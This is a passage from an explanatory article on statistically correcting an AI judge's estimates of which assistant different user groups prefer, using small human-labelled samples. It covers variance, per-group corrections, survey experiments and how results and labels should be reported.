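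The correction removes the bias on average, but measuring the gap on a small sample adds random error. Suppose the developer has 200 randomly sampled human labels from each group and a very large judged sample. In the minority, 11.25 per cent of people prefer the new assistant when the judge predicts the old one, a gap of +1. Another 30.25 per cent prefer the old one when the judge predicts the new one, a gap of −1. For everyone else the gap is 0. The variance of the gap is 0.415 − 0.19², or 0.379, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is $\sqrt{0.379/200}$, about 4.4 points. The average of the 200 human labels alone has a standard error of 3.5 points, so here the plain correction is less precise than not using the judge.

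Choosing the best weight avoids this loss. When the judged sample is very large, the smallest possible variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(H)}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(H)$ is the variance of people's answers and $\rho$ is the correlation between those answers and the judge's predictions within the group. The $n$ labels are then worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without a judge. The correlation is 0.21 in the minority and 0.59 in the majority, and the best weights are 0.21 and 0.58.

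| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, humans alone (points) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Standard error, plain correction | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Standard error, best weight | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| What 200 labels are worth, plain correction | 131 | 242 |
| What 200 labels are worth, best weight | 209 | 308 |

The judge saves the equivalent of 108 labels in the majority but only nine in the minority, where people are hardest to recruit. The saving in the minority may be even smaller, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same 200 labels.

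The number of labels saved depends on how well the judge distinguishes between cases, not on how accurate its average is. If the judge gave the correct average, say 45 per cent support, in every case, $\lambda\bar{J}_N$ and $\lambda\bar{J}_n$ would cancel out and leave only the human average. A correlation of 0.20 between the judge's answers and people's, which Peng and colleagues' digital twins achieved using about 500 answers from each person, would make 200 labels as informative as 208 without a judge. Making them as informative as 400 would take a correlation of 0.71.

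A developer also needs more human answers when opinion is closer to an even split. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that fewer than half of the minority prefer the new assistant, the developer would need about 780 human answers, or 740 with the judge's help. Showing that more than half of the majority prefer it would take about 190 human answers, or 120 with the judge's help.

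### Dividing a fixed number of answers

Krsteski and colleagues tested the correction on real surveys. They estimated the average daily calorie intake of about 8,500 participants in an American health survey, and the average answers to two Pew questions, one on living standards and one on the Supreme Court. They simulated the answers with four small models, either prompted or fine-tuned, and corrected the results with 100 human answers.

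Without correction, the four methods missed the true averages by 35 to 86 per cent, averaged over the three questions. The least accurate method used models trained on SubPOP. These models missed by 45 and 33 per cent on the two Pew questions and by 181 per cent on calories, a subject unlike anything in their training. Good average results after training on surveys therefore don't guarantee accuracy on a particular new question.

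The plain correction reduced the average errors to 7 to 19 per cent, but it made the 100 answers worth only 27 to 86. With the estimated best weight, the average errors were about 3 to 5 per cent and the answers were worth 101 to 114. The weights were small, averaging 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain human averages. Most of the fall in error came from the 100 real answers, and only a little from the models.

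Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers about calories between fine-tuning and correction. The average error was about 1.2 per cent when they used at most 200 answers for fine-tuning, and 3.0 per cent when they used at least 600. Heavier fine-tuning increased the value of the human answers by only about 1 per cent. They recommend using most of the answers for correction, although they tested the split on only one question. They make an exception for developers who want a model to answer follow-up questions, because the correction changes only the estimated average, not the simulated answers.

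A correction calculated from everyone's answers can make the estimate for one group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to the calorie estimates, the error fell by 34 to 49 per cent in six of the seven subgroups they report, but for women it rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent. In the two-group example, the judge reports 56.8 per cent support over all users when the true figure is 58.5. Adding the missing 1.7 points to every group's result would move the minority's from 64 to 65.7 per cent, further from the true figure of 45. The answers used to correct a group's result must therefore come from that group.

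The answers must also come from a random sample of the group, or from a sample that the developer has weighted to match it. If the 200 people are mostly young volunteers, the correction moves the estimate towards their views. Krsteski and colleagues assume simple random sampling and treat the survey answers as the truth, but acknowledge that real surveys don't fully meet either assumption.

### What a defensible certificate would report

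Before recruiting anyone, a developer can try the judge on questions the group has already answered. Wang and colleagues outline such an audit, including their profile-swapping test, for synthetic respondents. For each attribute and type of question, the audit counts how many real differences between groups the model reproduces, misses and reverses. It can show which groups most need new human answers, but it can't establish that the judge is right about a new assistant.

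The certificate should report results separately for each group. In the two-group example, with 200 labels per group and the best weight, typical results would be as follows.

| | Minority | Majority | Any other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 200 | 200 | None |
| Judge's result (%) | 64 | 56 | Not reported |
| Human-minus-judge gap (points) | −19 | +4 | Unknown |
| Corrected estimate (%) | 45 | 60 | Untested |
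| 95 per cent interval | 38 to 52 | 55 to 65 | Untested |

The developer could certify that most people in the majority group prefer the new assistant. It could not certify which assistant most of the minority group prefers, because that group's interval includes 50 per cent. It could still certify that support for the new assistant is lower in the minority group, because the estimated difference is 15 points, with an interval of about 6 to 24.

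Untested groups include subgroups of the tested ones. If only 20 of the 200 minority members are over 65, an estimate for them based on their answers alone would have a standard error of about 11 points. The certificate should list minority members over 65 as untested, since the figure for the whole minority may not apply to them.

A reader also needs to know how the developer found the raters, what question they answered and how much they agreed. The certificate should name the judge's model and prompt, because the measured gap applies only to that judge and that comparison. If the developer changes the judge or releases another version of the assistant, the gap may change, and measuring it again requires new human answers. A claim about how opinions are spread across a rating scale needs a corrected share and an interval for each rating.

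Calderon and colleagues encourage researchers to publish the human labels so that others can check the results. Publishing labels from a small group could identify the people who took part. In Wang and colleagues' Pew sample, four demographic facts singled out 0.1 per cent of respondents, and adding eight survey answers raised this to 90 per cent. A developer can avoid most of this risk by publishing totals instead. For a choice between two assistants, four counts per group are enough, one for each combination of the person's choice and the judge's. With those counts and the judge's average on the large sample, anyone can recalculate the estimate and its interval.
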